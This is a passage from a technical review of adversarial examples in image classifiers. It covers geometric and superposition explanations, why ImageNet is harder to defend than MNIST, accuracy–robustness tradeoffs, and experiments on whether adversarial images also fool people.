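Suppose half of the a's are 0.4 and half are 1.2, with an average of 0.8. In high dimensions, a random point's length is spread over all the coordinates, so the sum is close to 0.8 times the squared radius. This gives about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, and the network classifies both correctly. For a point that lies entirely along one axis, the sum is that axis's a times the squared radius. An axis with a = 1.2 gives 1.2 on the inner sphere, and an axis with a = 0.4 gives 0.68 on the outer sphere. The network misclassifies both points. Every axis therefore has an error on it, but in 500 dimensions a random test would almost never find one.

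Rare errors can also be close to ordinary points. If a classifier is wrong on a share μ of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, then at least half of all points on the sphere are within about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

of an error, wherever the errors are. (Φ⁻¹ is the function from randomised smoothing that converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.) In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 0.1% puts half of the points within 0.14 of an error, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only raises the distance to 0.21.

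The argument is weaker for real photographs, because they do not spread evenly over a sphere. If photographs of one class vary in only about 20 effective dimensions, as Salvatore and colleagues estimate, the same formula with an error rate of 0.1% gives a distance of 0.69, which is no longer close. The error rate is also a poor guide to robustness in practice. AdvXL makes more errors on clean ImageNet photographs than the best ordinary network, yet ordinary networks are the ones that fail almost completely under attack. Something other than the number of errors must explain why their errors lie so close to the photographs.

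Geometric arguments can also apply to untrained networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses related inequalities to prove that networks with random weights have adversarial examples, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also presents vulnerability as typical of such networks. These networks cannot have learned fragile features from data, but the labels they assign are also meaningless, so their vulnerability may have a different cause from that of trained networks.

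### How much of image space a network calls "cat"

Goodfellow and colleagues noticed in 2014 that networks give confident labels to pure noise. Their digit-recognition network assigned a digit to 98.35% of random noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Salvatore and colleagues built an explanation of adversarial examples around this kind of failure. They call the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class the network's perceptual manifold for that class. They collected images that a network confidently calls "cat" and compared the number of dimensions these images vary in with the number for real photographs of cats.

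To sample the set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave the chosen class a probability above 90%, or 80% on ImageNet. They then measured the samples' dimension in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variance λ in each of the samples' D principal directions:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If they vary in only two directions, with one variance nine times the other, it is 1.2.

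The two-nearest-neighbour measure compares each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. In d dimensions, a fraction t⁻ᵈ of samples have a second-closest neighbour at least t times as far away as the closest. For example, the second-closest is at least 10% further away for 83% of samples in two dimensions, but for only 15% in 20 dimensions. Measuring a high dimension accurately this way takes impossibly many samples, so the high values are lower limits.

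| Images of one class | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |
| ImageNet photographs | about 20 | not given |
| ImageNet, ordinary network | over 130,000 of 150,528 | not given |

CLIP gave similar results. The images it matched to "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise and varied in over 135,000 dimensions, as did images it matched to a meaningless string of letters.

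Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with this many dimensions fills so much of image space that it comes close to every photograph, whatever the photograph shows. They illustrate this with a toy model in which the "cat" set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, at a random position in a space of D dimensions. The ellipsoid has no width in the other D − d directions, so a random point's average squared distance from it includes

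(D − d) / 6

With D = 3,072, this is 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. A second term accounts for points beyond the ellipsoid's edge along the directions it spans. In simulations, the total fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

A squared distance of 50 is a distance of 7.1, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most 1.7. The toy model therefore shows that adding dimensions brings the set closer, but it doesn't show that a normal attack could reach it.

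The test on real networks used 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The more robust networks generally had lower-dimensional sets, and those sets were further from random starting images. The ImageNet networks that Salvatore and colleagues tested showed the same trends. In the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, some samples from the lowest-dimensional classes looked like horses, dogs or deer instead of noise.

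### Does the dimension cause the vulnerability?

The correlation does not show that high dimension causes adversarial examples, because adversarial training could produce both robustness and a smaller set without one leading to the other. The correlation is also loose. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, almost the same as an undefended network's, and its lowest ratio, for dogs, was still 1,397.

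A deeper problem is that the measurements depend on the sensitivity they are meant to explain. All the samples start as random noise, which varies equally in every direction. If a tiny change to the noise is enough to make a network output "cat", the finished samples are still almost pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have an estimated participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and about 131,000 at ImageNet's, very close to the figures for ordinary networks. The high dimension may therefore be another sign that small changes have large effects, rather than an explanation of why they do.

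The comparison with photographs is uneven too, because Salvatore and colleagues sampled from all the images the network would accept, but measured only existing photographs for the human set. People would also confidently recognise cats in drawings, in odd colours or under heavy noise, so the human set is larger than the set of photographs, though surely nowhere near as large as the network's.

A direct test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional sets, without using adversarial examples in training, and then measure their robust accuracy. None of the 18 networks was trained to lower the dimension.

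### Features that share neurons

Another explanation comes from research into how networks store information. A network seems to represent each feature, such as "has fur", as a direction in the space defined by a layer's numbers. A layer with 500 numbers has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. To store more features than that, the network must use directions that partly overlap, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others.

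This causes little trouble on ordinary images, where few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many of them together. If 200 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, and the attacker raises each one by 0.1, the "cat" reading rises by

200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1

The sum works like Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, with features in place of pixels.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on an artificial task in which they could recalculate the right answer after any perturbation. When the network had fewer internal numbers than classes, its representations of the classes had to overlap, and PGD found perturbations very close to those that the overlaps predicted. When it had one internal number per class, 1,000 attacks at each budget they tried produced no adversarial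 examples. Transfer depended on whether two networks had arranged their features alike. It rose from 5% when the inputs were unrelated to 98% when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

The link was weaker on photographs. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the last layer of a vision transformer and tested whether overlap between classes there predicted how an attack changed the scores of uninvolved classes. When the narrow layer had two numbers to represent CIFAR-10's ten classes, the correlation was 0.89. With ten numbers, it was 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Overlap in that layer therefore explains little about attacks on the ten-number version, although overlap in earlier layers might explain more. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

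Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the main cause may be superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has internal numbers by letting them overlap. In a toy network that stored up to 100 features in 20 numbers, more superposition generally made the network more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. On ImageNet networks, they could test only whether robust networks have less superposition, and only indirectly. They trained a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. It was more accurate for robust networks, as expected if their features overlap less. PGD images also activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as clean images did.

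Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason why the autoencoder's rebuilding was more accurate, but the fragile-features account provides one. If adversarial training stops a network from using thousands of faint patterns, the autoencoder has less to rebuild, whether or not the remaining features overlap.

Researchers are still proposing new explanations. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists earlier work that attributes the vulnerability to layers amplifying some directions too much. It investigates the opposite possibility, that weaknesses lie in the directions that a layer shrinks most.

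### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these accounts are compatible because they describe different parts of the process. A network could learn fragile patterns from its data, store them in overlapping directions, and respond to them almost linearly, so that small changes to an image add up. The result could be sets of confidently labelled images that spread through most of image space. The main disagreement is over which of these would have to change to make the network robust.

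Ilyas and colleagues' adjusted images are the best evidence so far on that question. Networks trained on them in the ordinary way, with the same number of input pixels, were more robust than networks trained on the original images, so neither the number of pixels nor ordinary training can be the whole cause. The result favours the fragile-features explanation, but it doesn't exclude superposition, because the adjusted images may also leave the network with fewer features to store.

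The two accounts differ on what makes a feature fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, the pattern in the photographs is itself fragile, so a network with unlimited capacity would still learn it and still be vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues say that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with. On their account, more capacity should help, at least if the network uses it to separate its features.

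Gorton and Lewis also read the mislabelled-image experiment differently. They propose that the new network learned from the perturbations because these contained mixtures of useful features that happened to overlap in the old network. If so, a network that arranges its features differently should learn much less from the images. If the perturbations instead contain patterns from real photographs, the arrangement should matter far less. Researchers can control how features overlap in toy networks but not, Gorton and Lewis note, in full-size ones.

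## Why is ImageNet harder to defend than handwritten digits?

The strongest MNIST network in the 2025 comparison loses three points of accuracy when an attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.3. AdvXL, the strongest ImageNet network, loses 13 points when the limit is 4/255, about 19 times smaller. ImageNet photographs have more pixels than the digits, more varied content, more classes and fewer training examples per class, so comparing the two datasets directly can't show which difference matters. To separate these factors, researchers have varied one at a time, usually on small images, or designed simple classification problems in which they can prove a factor's effect.

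### The number of pixels

An image with n values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube, and a classifier divides the cube into one region per class. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used this geometry to prove a limit on every classifier. If the "cat" region fills no more than half of the cube, the other regions together fill at least half. When the cube has many dimensions, almost every point in it is close to any set that large, so almost every point in the cat region is a short distance from a point with a different label.

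More exactly, take a random image from one class. The probability that the classifier either gets it wrong already or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε is at least

1 − U·e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density that the class's images reach anywhere in the cube. It is 1 if they spread evenly over the whole cube, and it grows as they crowd together. The formula includes a correction from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which fixed a typo in the original. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.3%. On an ImageNet picture, a perturbation of length 1, spread evenly, changes each value by only two-thirds of a grey level.

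Real photographs are not spread evenly, and even slight unevenness can remove the guarantee. Suppose the images of a class avoid 0.1% of the range of each value. In ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions, they fill at most 0.999^150,528 of the cube, or about 10⁻⁶⁵, so U is at least 10⁶⁵. The theorem guarantees nothing once U passes about 10⁵² at ε = 6.1, the length of the longest perturbation that a budget of 4/255 allows.

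Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how concentrated real classes are by fitting a box around each class's images. For a set of vegetable seed photographs, the box's typical side length shrank from 0.45 at 32×32 pixels to 0.05 at 96×96. These figures are rough because the researchers had to add tens of thousands of altered copies to have enough images. But if classes are anywhere near this concentrated, the theorem's guarantee is below zero for realistic perturbations.

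Shafahi and colleagues also concluded that the number of pixels is not the cause. They proved that Tanay and Griffin's result for linear classifiers holds for the best possible classifier too. Doubling a digit's width and height by repeating pixels doubles the ℓ2 length of the perturbation an attacker needs, so the change per pixel stays the same. Networks with ordinary training did become easier to fool as the digits grew. With adversarial training, however, the perturbations that networks withstood doubled in length from 28×28 to 56×56 digits and again from 56×56 to 112×112, as the proof predicts.

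They then compared the 56×56 digits with CIFAR-10. The inputs are almost the same size (3,136 and 3,072 values), and both datasets have 10 classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the images. In their theory, a more varied class has a lower U and less protection, though they did not measure U for either dataset.

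SVHN, a dataset of house numbers cropped from street photographs, is a closer comparison with MNIST because its classes are also the digits 0 to 9 and its standard training set, at about 73,000 images, is only slightly larger. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained SVHN networks with several forms of adversarial training, and their robust accuracy was between 51% and 63% at a budget of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept 89% at a budget almost ten times as large, so digits are easy to defend only when they are clean black-and-white shapes.

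### The same pictures at different sizes

A 2026 experiment by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues seems at first to contradict the results with enlarged digits. They shrank large pictures to four sizes, from 400×400 down to 64×64 pixels, and searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled each network, using three datasets, four network designs and four training methods. On photographs of 30 kinds of food, fooling the most robust network on 90% of images required a typical change of 4.5 grey levels per value at 64×64, but only 1.9 at 400×400. When the task was to identify which of ten AI image generators had made a picture, the figure fell from about 2.1 grey levels to 0.4.

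The two experiments differ in that enlarging a digit adds pixels but no detail, while a large photograph contains detail that its small version lacks. The effect was strongest for the AI-generated pictures, where networks probably rely on faint traces left by the generator.

A network need not be less robust on large pictures than on small ones. It could first shrink each picture by averaging neighbouring pixels, which never increases the typical change per pixel, and then classify the result as the small-picture network does. The trained networks did worse, which suggests that they had learned to use fine detail that is easy to disturb. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open, saying it could be the pictures, the geometry of large inputs or the design of the networks.

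### The amount of training data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network could classify almost all of its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Much of this resistance to attack did not carry over to new images. On MNIST, the two figures were close.

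To study how much data robustness needs, they analysed two artificial problems in which each example consists of d measurements. In the Gaussian model, the averages of the two classes are opposites, and each example is its class's average plus normally distributed noise in each measurement. They set the noise so that one training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy.

Suppose d is 10,000, the averages are +1 or −1 in every measurement, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The simplest classifier uses one training example as its list of weights. A new example from the same class scores about 10,000, give or take 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. But most of each weight is noise, and the average weight has size 4.1. An attacker who changes every measurement by 0.5 can lower the score by

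0.5 × 4.1 × 10,000 ≈ 20,000

which makes the classifier almost always wrong. Averaging 25 training examples cuts the noise in the weights from 5 to 1 and their average size to 1.17. The attacker can now lower the score by only about 5,800, so the classifier stays right.

In general, the number of examples needed for robustness at an ℓ∞ budget of ε lies between

c₁ε²√d / log d and c₂ε²√d

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Schmidt and colleagues proved the lower limit for every learning method, so a better algorithm can't avoid it. √d is 28 for an MNIST-sized input and 388 for an ImageNet-sized one, about 14 times as large. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photographs per class, compared with 6,000 on MNIST. Photographs are not an average plus random noise, though, so the factor of 14 is not a forecast.

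In the Bernoulli model, every measurement is +1 or −1, and each agrees with the class's pattern slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy. A linear classifier needs many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each measurement to +1 or −1 does not. Schmidt and colleagues compare this model to MNIST, where thresholding the pixels protects a classifier in the same way.

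The experiments agree with the comparison. A built-in threshold layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST training images needed for robustness but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. The experiments did not include ImageNet.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, built a problem in which a robust classifier needs far more data than an ordinary one. Suppose each example has 20 large measurements, each +1 or −1, and one tiny measurement. An arbitrary rule assigns a label of +1 or −1 to each of the 1,048,576 combinations of the large measurements, and the tiny measurement always has the same sign as the label. A classifier can be perfectly accurate by reading the tiny measurement, but an attacker can erase it.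 A robust classifier has to learn the rule instead, and 10,000 examples cover less than 1% of the combinations. It can only guess the labels of the rest, so its robust accuracy stays below 51%, even though a perfect robust classifier exists. Each additional large measurement doubles the data needed.

CIFAR-10 resembles this problem in one way. Prach and Lampert split its images into 3,072 directions, ordered by how much the images vary in each. An ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy when the first 512 directions were removed, which left about 2% of the variance. When given only the first 16 directions, which hold about 72% of the variance, an ordinary network reached only 43% accuracy. Much of what helps a network classify new images is therefore in faint patterns, which agrees with Ilyas and colleagues' account of fragile features.

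They also trained networks on subsets of the data, with the same total computation each time. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy by about five points at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. More data also helped on MNIST and CIFAR-100, while more computation without more data helped much less.

For ImageNet, the best evidence on the effect of more data comes from AdvXL, where training on about ten times as many pictures with the same amount of computation added only 1.4 points of robust accuracy. More data clearly helps on photographs, but it is not known how much of the gap with MNIST it could close.

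### The size of the network

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network may need to be very large to fit its training data smoothly. Smoothness here means a small Lipschitz constant, L. For n training examples in d dimensions and a network with p parameters, the law is, leaving out constants and logarithms,

L ≥ √(nd/p)

In classical theory, about n parameters are enough to fit n examples. By this law, a network of that size has an L of at least √d, so small changes to the input can change its output a lot. Keeping L near 1 takes about nd parameters.

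The proof starts with one fixed smooth function and random labels of +1 and −1. In many dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so the chance that it matches all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², and rearranging this gives the law.

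The law rests on three assumptions:

- The network's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not enormous.
- The examples come from a distribution with a property called isoperimetry, which means that smooth functions are nearly constant over most of it. A mixture of such distributions also qualifies.
- The labels contain noise, and the network fits the training data so closely that it has learned some of the noise.

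The law also concerns smoothness and training error, whereas robust accuracy is measured on new images. Bubeck and Sellke call their estimates for real datasets highly speculative. For d they use an effective dimension, the number of ways images actually vary, which is much smaller than the number of pixels. With 60,000 digits and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law gives an estimate of 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters for MNIST. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 2×10⁵ parameters and reached about 95% at 3×10⁶, so the estimate is too high for the jump but closer than the classical rule.

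"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that a robust ImageNet model needs 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. The paper suggests that networks may have been too small to be robust on ImageNet. But its calculation used 14 million images, and the standard 1,000-class training set has 1.28 million. The smaller number lowers the estimate to between 10⁹ and 10¹⁰ parameters, and AdvXL, with a billion, is at the bottom of that range.

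The effective dimension is even less certain. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, and Salvatore and colleagues estimate about 20 for a single class. A dimension of 40 would lower the requirement to 50 million parameters, fewer than the largest robust networks had before AdvXL. The law is therefore too imprecise to determine whether today's networks are large enough.

Later theory weakens the case for extreme size. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that without the isoperimetry assumption, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. In *Does Order Matter* (2026), More, Das and colleagues discuss a version of the law for arbitrary data, in which L must be at least on the order of n^(1/d). For 1.28 million images in 40 dimensions, n^(1/d) is only 1.4. They also tried to connect the law to performance on new data, which Bubeck and Sellke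 had left open, and proved that if a network is smooth and fits noisy labels too closely, its loss under attack must be higher on new data than on its training data. This result concerns overfitting and does not determine how large an ImageNet network should be.

Experiments on network size give mixed results. Mądry and colleagues' smallest MNIST networks could not learn from PGD examples, so some minimum size is necessary. But Prach and Lampert trained networks that fitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set robustly and still did poorly on test images, so something other than size limited them. AdvXL's results on ImageNet also suggest that extra size helps mainly when there is enough data.

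### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

Some researchers have argued that high accuracy and high robustness may be impossible to combine. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for an artificial problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each example has one strong measurement, which equals the label 95% of the time and has the wrong sign otherwise. It also has d weak measurements, each normally distributed with an average of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

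With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak measurement is almost useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every measurement by 0.06 can shift the average from +0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that relies on it is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong measurement is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

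No classifier here can combine the best clean accuracy with the best robust accuracy. The strong measurement is wrong for 5% of examples, and a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them. On the rest, it must follow the weak measurements and ignore the strong one. The attacker takes an example whose strong measurement is right and shifts the weak ones, which makes it look exactly like an example of the other class whose strong measurement is wrong. The classifier follows the weak measurements again and gets the wrong answer. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. More training data can't help, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy is part of the problem itself.

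Tsipras and colleagues also ran experiments on real images. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, but lowered it with the full datasets. This fits their theory, but the drop could also come from the limits of current training methods.

Yang and colleagues argue that classes of real images do not overlap, unlike those in the artificial problem. For every training image, they found the closest image with a different label, measured by the ℓ∞ norm. If all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, an attacker who can change each pixel value by less than r can't bring an image closer to another class than to its own. A classifier that picks the class containing the nearest possible image would then be perfectly accurate and robust against this attacker.

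| Dataset | Closest images of different classes | Half that distance | Budget they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. Half the distance on Restricted ImageNet is also well above the usual ImageNet perturbation budget of 4/255 (0.016). On these measurements, nothing about the images rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

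This is a good reply to the claim that a conflict is inevitable, but the test is easy to pass. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.18 requires at least one of an image's 150,528 values to differ by 46 grey levels, which is true of almost any two photographs. The distance between existing images can also be misleading. On MNIST, half the distance is 0.37, yet Tramèr and colleagues found that changes of up to 0.3 could turn about a quarter of digits into digits that people read differently. Restricted ImageNet's classes are also broad, so the test does not compare similar breeds of dog.

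The perfect classifier in the proof is also built from every possible image of each class, while a real one has only its training set. Yang and colleagues accept that the open problem is how to train such a classifier. They found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 left a gap of 50 points between robust accuracy on training and test images. They added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one of them. With TRADES, this narrowed the gap from 43 points to 26 and raised robust test accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%. Part of the apparent conflict therefore comes from poor generalisation, though dropout removed only a small part of the conflict.

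### The number and similarity of classes

More classes give an attacker more wrong answers to aim for. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance of reaching any particular wrong class, independently of the others. The chance of reaching at least one is then 0.9% with MNIST's nine wrong classes and 63% with ImageNet's 999. The chances are not independent in reality, but the calculation shows how much the number of classes could matter.

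In experiments on small images, networks became more vulnerable as they had to tell more classes apart. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports this for networks with ordinary training on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports the same trend even with the total number of training images fixed at 10,000. That test used only a one-step attack, and part of the effect may come from each class having fewer images as the number of classes rose.

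*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) describes an experiment that merged CIFAR-10 classes into a single "other" class. Reducing the number of classes from 10 to 6 made little difference to robust accuracy, but reducing it to 4 or 2 raised accuracy substantially. The number of classes alone therefore predicts robust accuracy poorly, and it probably matters which classes remain.

Attackers can most easily make a network confuse classes that look alike. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, a 2021 study of six datasets, robust networks under attack often confused 6 and 8 on SVHN. On STL-10, a set of small photographs, attacks almost never made them mistake a dog for a truck. ImageNet has many classes as similar as 6 and 8, including breeds of dog that most people can't tell apart.

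Restricted ImageNet gives a rough idea of what happens when those fine distinctions disappear. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained networks had about 90% clean accuracy on it and 82% under a 10-step PGD attack. The budget was 0.005, less than a third of 4/255, so the result is not comparable with AdvXL's 71%. It shows that networks classifying full-size photographs can be fairly robust to very small perturbations when the classes are broad. We still lack an experiment that merges ImageNet's classes step by step while keeping the photographs, budget and training method the same.

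### Label errors and the cost of training

Wrong labels could make a dataset harder to defend. If a training photograph of a cat is labeled "dog", a network that fits that label must also classify some very similar images as "dog", and an attacker can then alter other cat photographs slightly to turn them into such images. Wrong labels in the test set also lower both clean and robust accuracy, because correct predictions on those images are counted as errors.

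There is little evidence on how much label errors contribute to the gap with MNIST. Yang and colleagues found three pairs of duplicate images and two very noisy ones in Restricted ImageNet's training set. Their search could find a wrong label only if a nearly identical image had a different label, so we can infer little from it about the total number of errors. Measuring the effect would require correcting ImageNet's labels and repeating adversarial training.

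The cost of adversarial training seems to matter mostly because it limits everything else. Before AdvXL, it kept both networks and datasets small.

### How well each explanation is supported

The best-supported explanation is that MNIST is unusually easy to defend. Thresholding protects its black-and-white images but does nothing for CIFAR-10, and robust accuracy is much lower on colour images of house numbers than on MNIST, even though both have the same ten classes. The number of pixels alone does not explain the gap, because enlarged digits are as easy to defend as small ones. However, fine detail in large photographs does seem to make trained networks more fragile.

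Experiments also directly support a shortage of training data as a cause, but most of the controlled tests used small images, and extra data alone improved robustness on ImageNet only modestly. The evidence consistently suggests that having more classes, and more similar ones, makes a model harder to defend, though it comes from small datasets and sometimes from tests with weak attacks.

The √d requirement, the law of robustness and the conflict between accuracy and robustness come from proofs about simplified problems. These proofs show that too little data, too few parameters or a true conflict could each make a task hard to defend. They don't show how much each one contributes to making ImageNet harder to defend than MNIST.

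## Do people misread the same images?

People see a panda in the standard illustration with or without the perturbation, and researchers often treat this as proof that a robust classifier of photographs is possible. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that if the brain resists a class of adversarial examples, some mechanism for resisting them must exist, and engineers could look for it. If the brain doesn't resist them, engineers might do better to build systems that stay secure even when the classifier is fooled.

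Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer, so experimenters have to make adversarial examples on networks and test whether they transfer to people. Black-box attacks like this can make a classifier look far more robust than it is, so measurements of human robustness are upper limits.

### A glimpse of the image

To make transfer to people as likely as possible, Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten ImageNet networks at once and gave each one an extra first layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. The perturbations measured 32/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. People could see the perturbations, but with unlimited time they generally still recognised the object.

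In the experiment, 38 people saw each image for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flashes of random black-and-white patterns. They then chose between two classes, such as dog and cat. As a control, the researchers added the same perturbation upside down, which keeps its size and texture but hardly affects networks. People made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later reported an increase of between 4 and 9 percentage points in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, which also covers this experiment. The attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on two networks that were not used to make the images.

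A second test checked whether the perturbations did more than degrade the image. People had to choose between two classes for an object that belonged to neither. For example, they had to call an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" either a dog or a cat. For all three pairs of classes, they chose the attacker's class more than half the time, whereas simple damage to the image would favour neither answer.

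Elsayed and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effect mostly disappears with longer viewing. The brain has many feedback connections, which need time to work and which the attacked networks lack. These connections may make people robust, or people may still be vulnerable, but to perturbations that an attack on networks without feedback can't find. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

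### Unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255. They showed people two altered copies of the same picture and asked which looked more like a given class. For example, both copies might show an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The omelette itself doesn't help people decide which copy is more cat-like, so even a slight effect of the perturbation can show up in their answers.

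Just under 400 people took part in each of three such experiments. Averaged over the four budgets, they chose the copy that the networks favoured on roughly 54% to 56% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. In the experiment with two competing classes, they did so on 52% of trials at a budget of 2/255. A separate network, not used to make the perturbations, agreed with the original networks on 85.3% of trials.

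The perturbations do influence people, but the effect is a slight preference between two odd pictures. When people had to name the object in a single image, they made relatively few errors even with perturbations as large as 16/255. These results are only weak evidence against the view that human vision is robust to small perturbations generated using ordinary networks.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, argued that people and machines have more in common than this. They found that people can often anticipate the label a machine will give to an adversarial image, even one that looks like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and came partly from educated guesses based on features such as colour. The agreement dropped to near chance when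 they controlled the choice of images and answers. Correctly guessing a machine's label also doesn't mean that a person is fooled by the image.

People also cope with some changes far too large for any small-norm budget. Zimmerli and colleagues covered photographs with semi-transparent geometric patterns, using a setting that did the most damage to some of their networks. Six people still identified more than 93% of the objects at every difficulty level, although the patterns were not designed to confuse people. Most of the networks in the comparison often did much worse, from the easy level onwards.

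### Attacking people through robust networks

People appear less resistant to perturbations that come from an adversarially trained network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, perturbed ImageNet photographs of animals using an ordinary network and several robust versions of it. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from nine groups, such as dogs, frogs and birds.

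At an ℓ2 budget of 30, perturbations from one robust network led people to choose a different group from the original about 90% of the time. Perturbations from the ordinary network had very little effect. When the perturbations targeted a specific group, people chose that group 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

The budget is large by ImageNet standards. Spread evenly, a perturbation of length 30 changes every value by about 20 grey levels, and it is five times as long as the longest one that a budget of 4/255 allows. The result therefore leaves open whether people can be fooled at 4/255, but it does show that human vision has weaknesses that attacks on ordinary networks had not revealed. To cause the same disruption, Gaziv and colleagues needed perturbations about twice as strong for people as for a second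 robust network of the same kind. The comparison is fair because both the people and the second network faced transferred examples.

These people may not have made mistakes. Image labels come from people, so if most people see a dog in an altered picture of a frog, "dog" may be the right answer.

### How high robust accuracy should go

The same problem affects the standard CIFAR-10 test. Under AutoAttack, Bartoldson and colleagues' best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team then labelled those images and got about 64% right. If people also correctly labelled all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%, compared with the network's 73.71%.

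The team also had GPT-4 label the images. They called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers were right, or if one person was right and highly confident. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. On 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%.

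Based on these figures, about 90% is the highest robust accuracy worth aiming for on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because a network that scored 100% would give the original label to images in which people see something else. The team's scaling law also levels off at about 90%.

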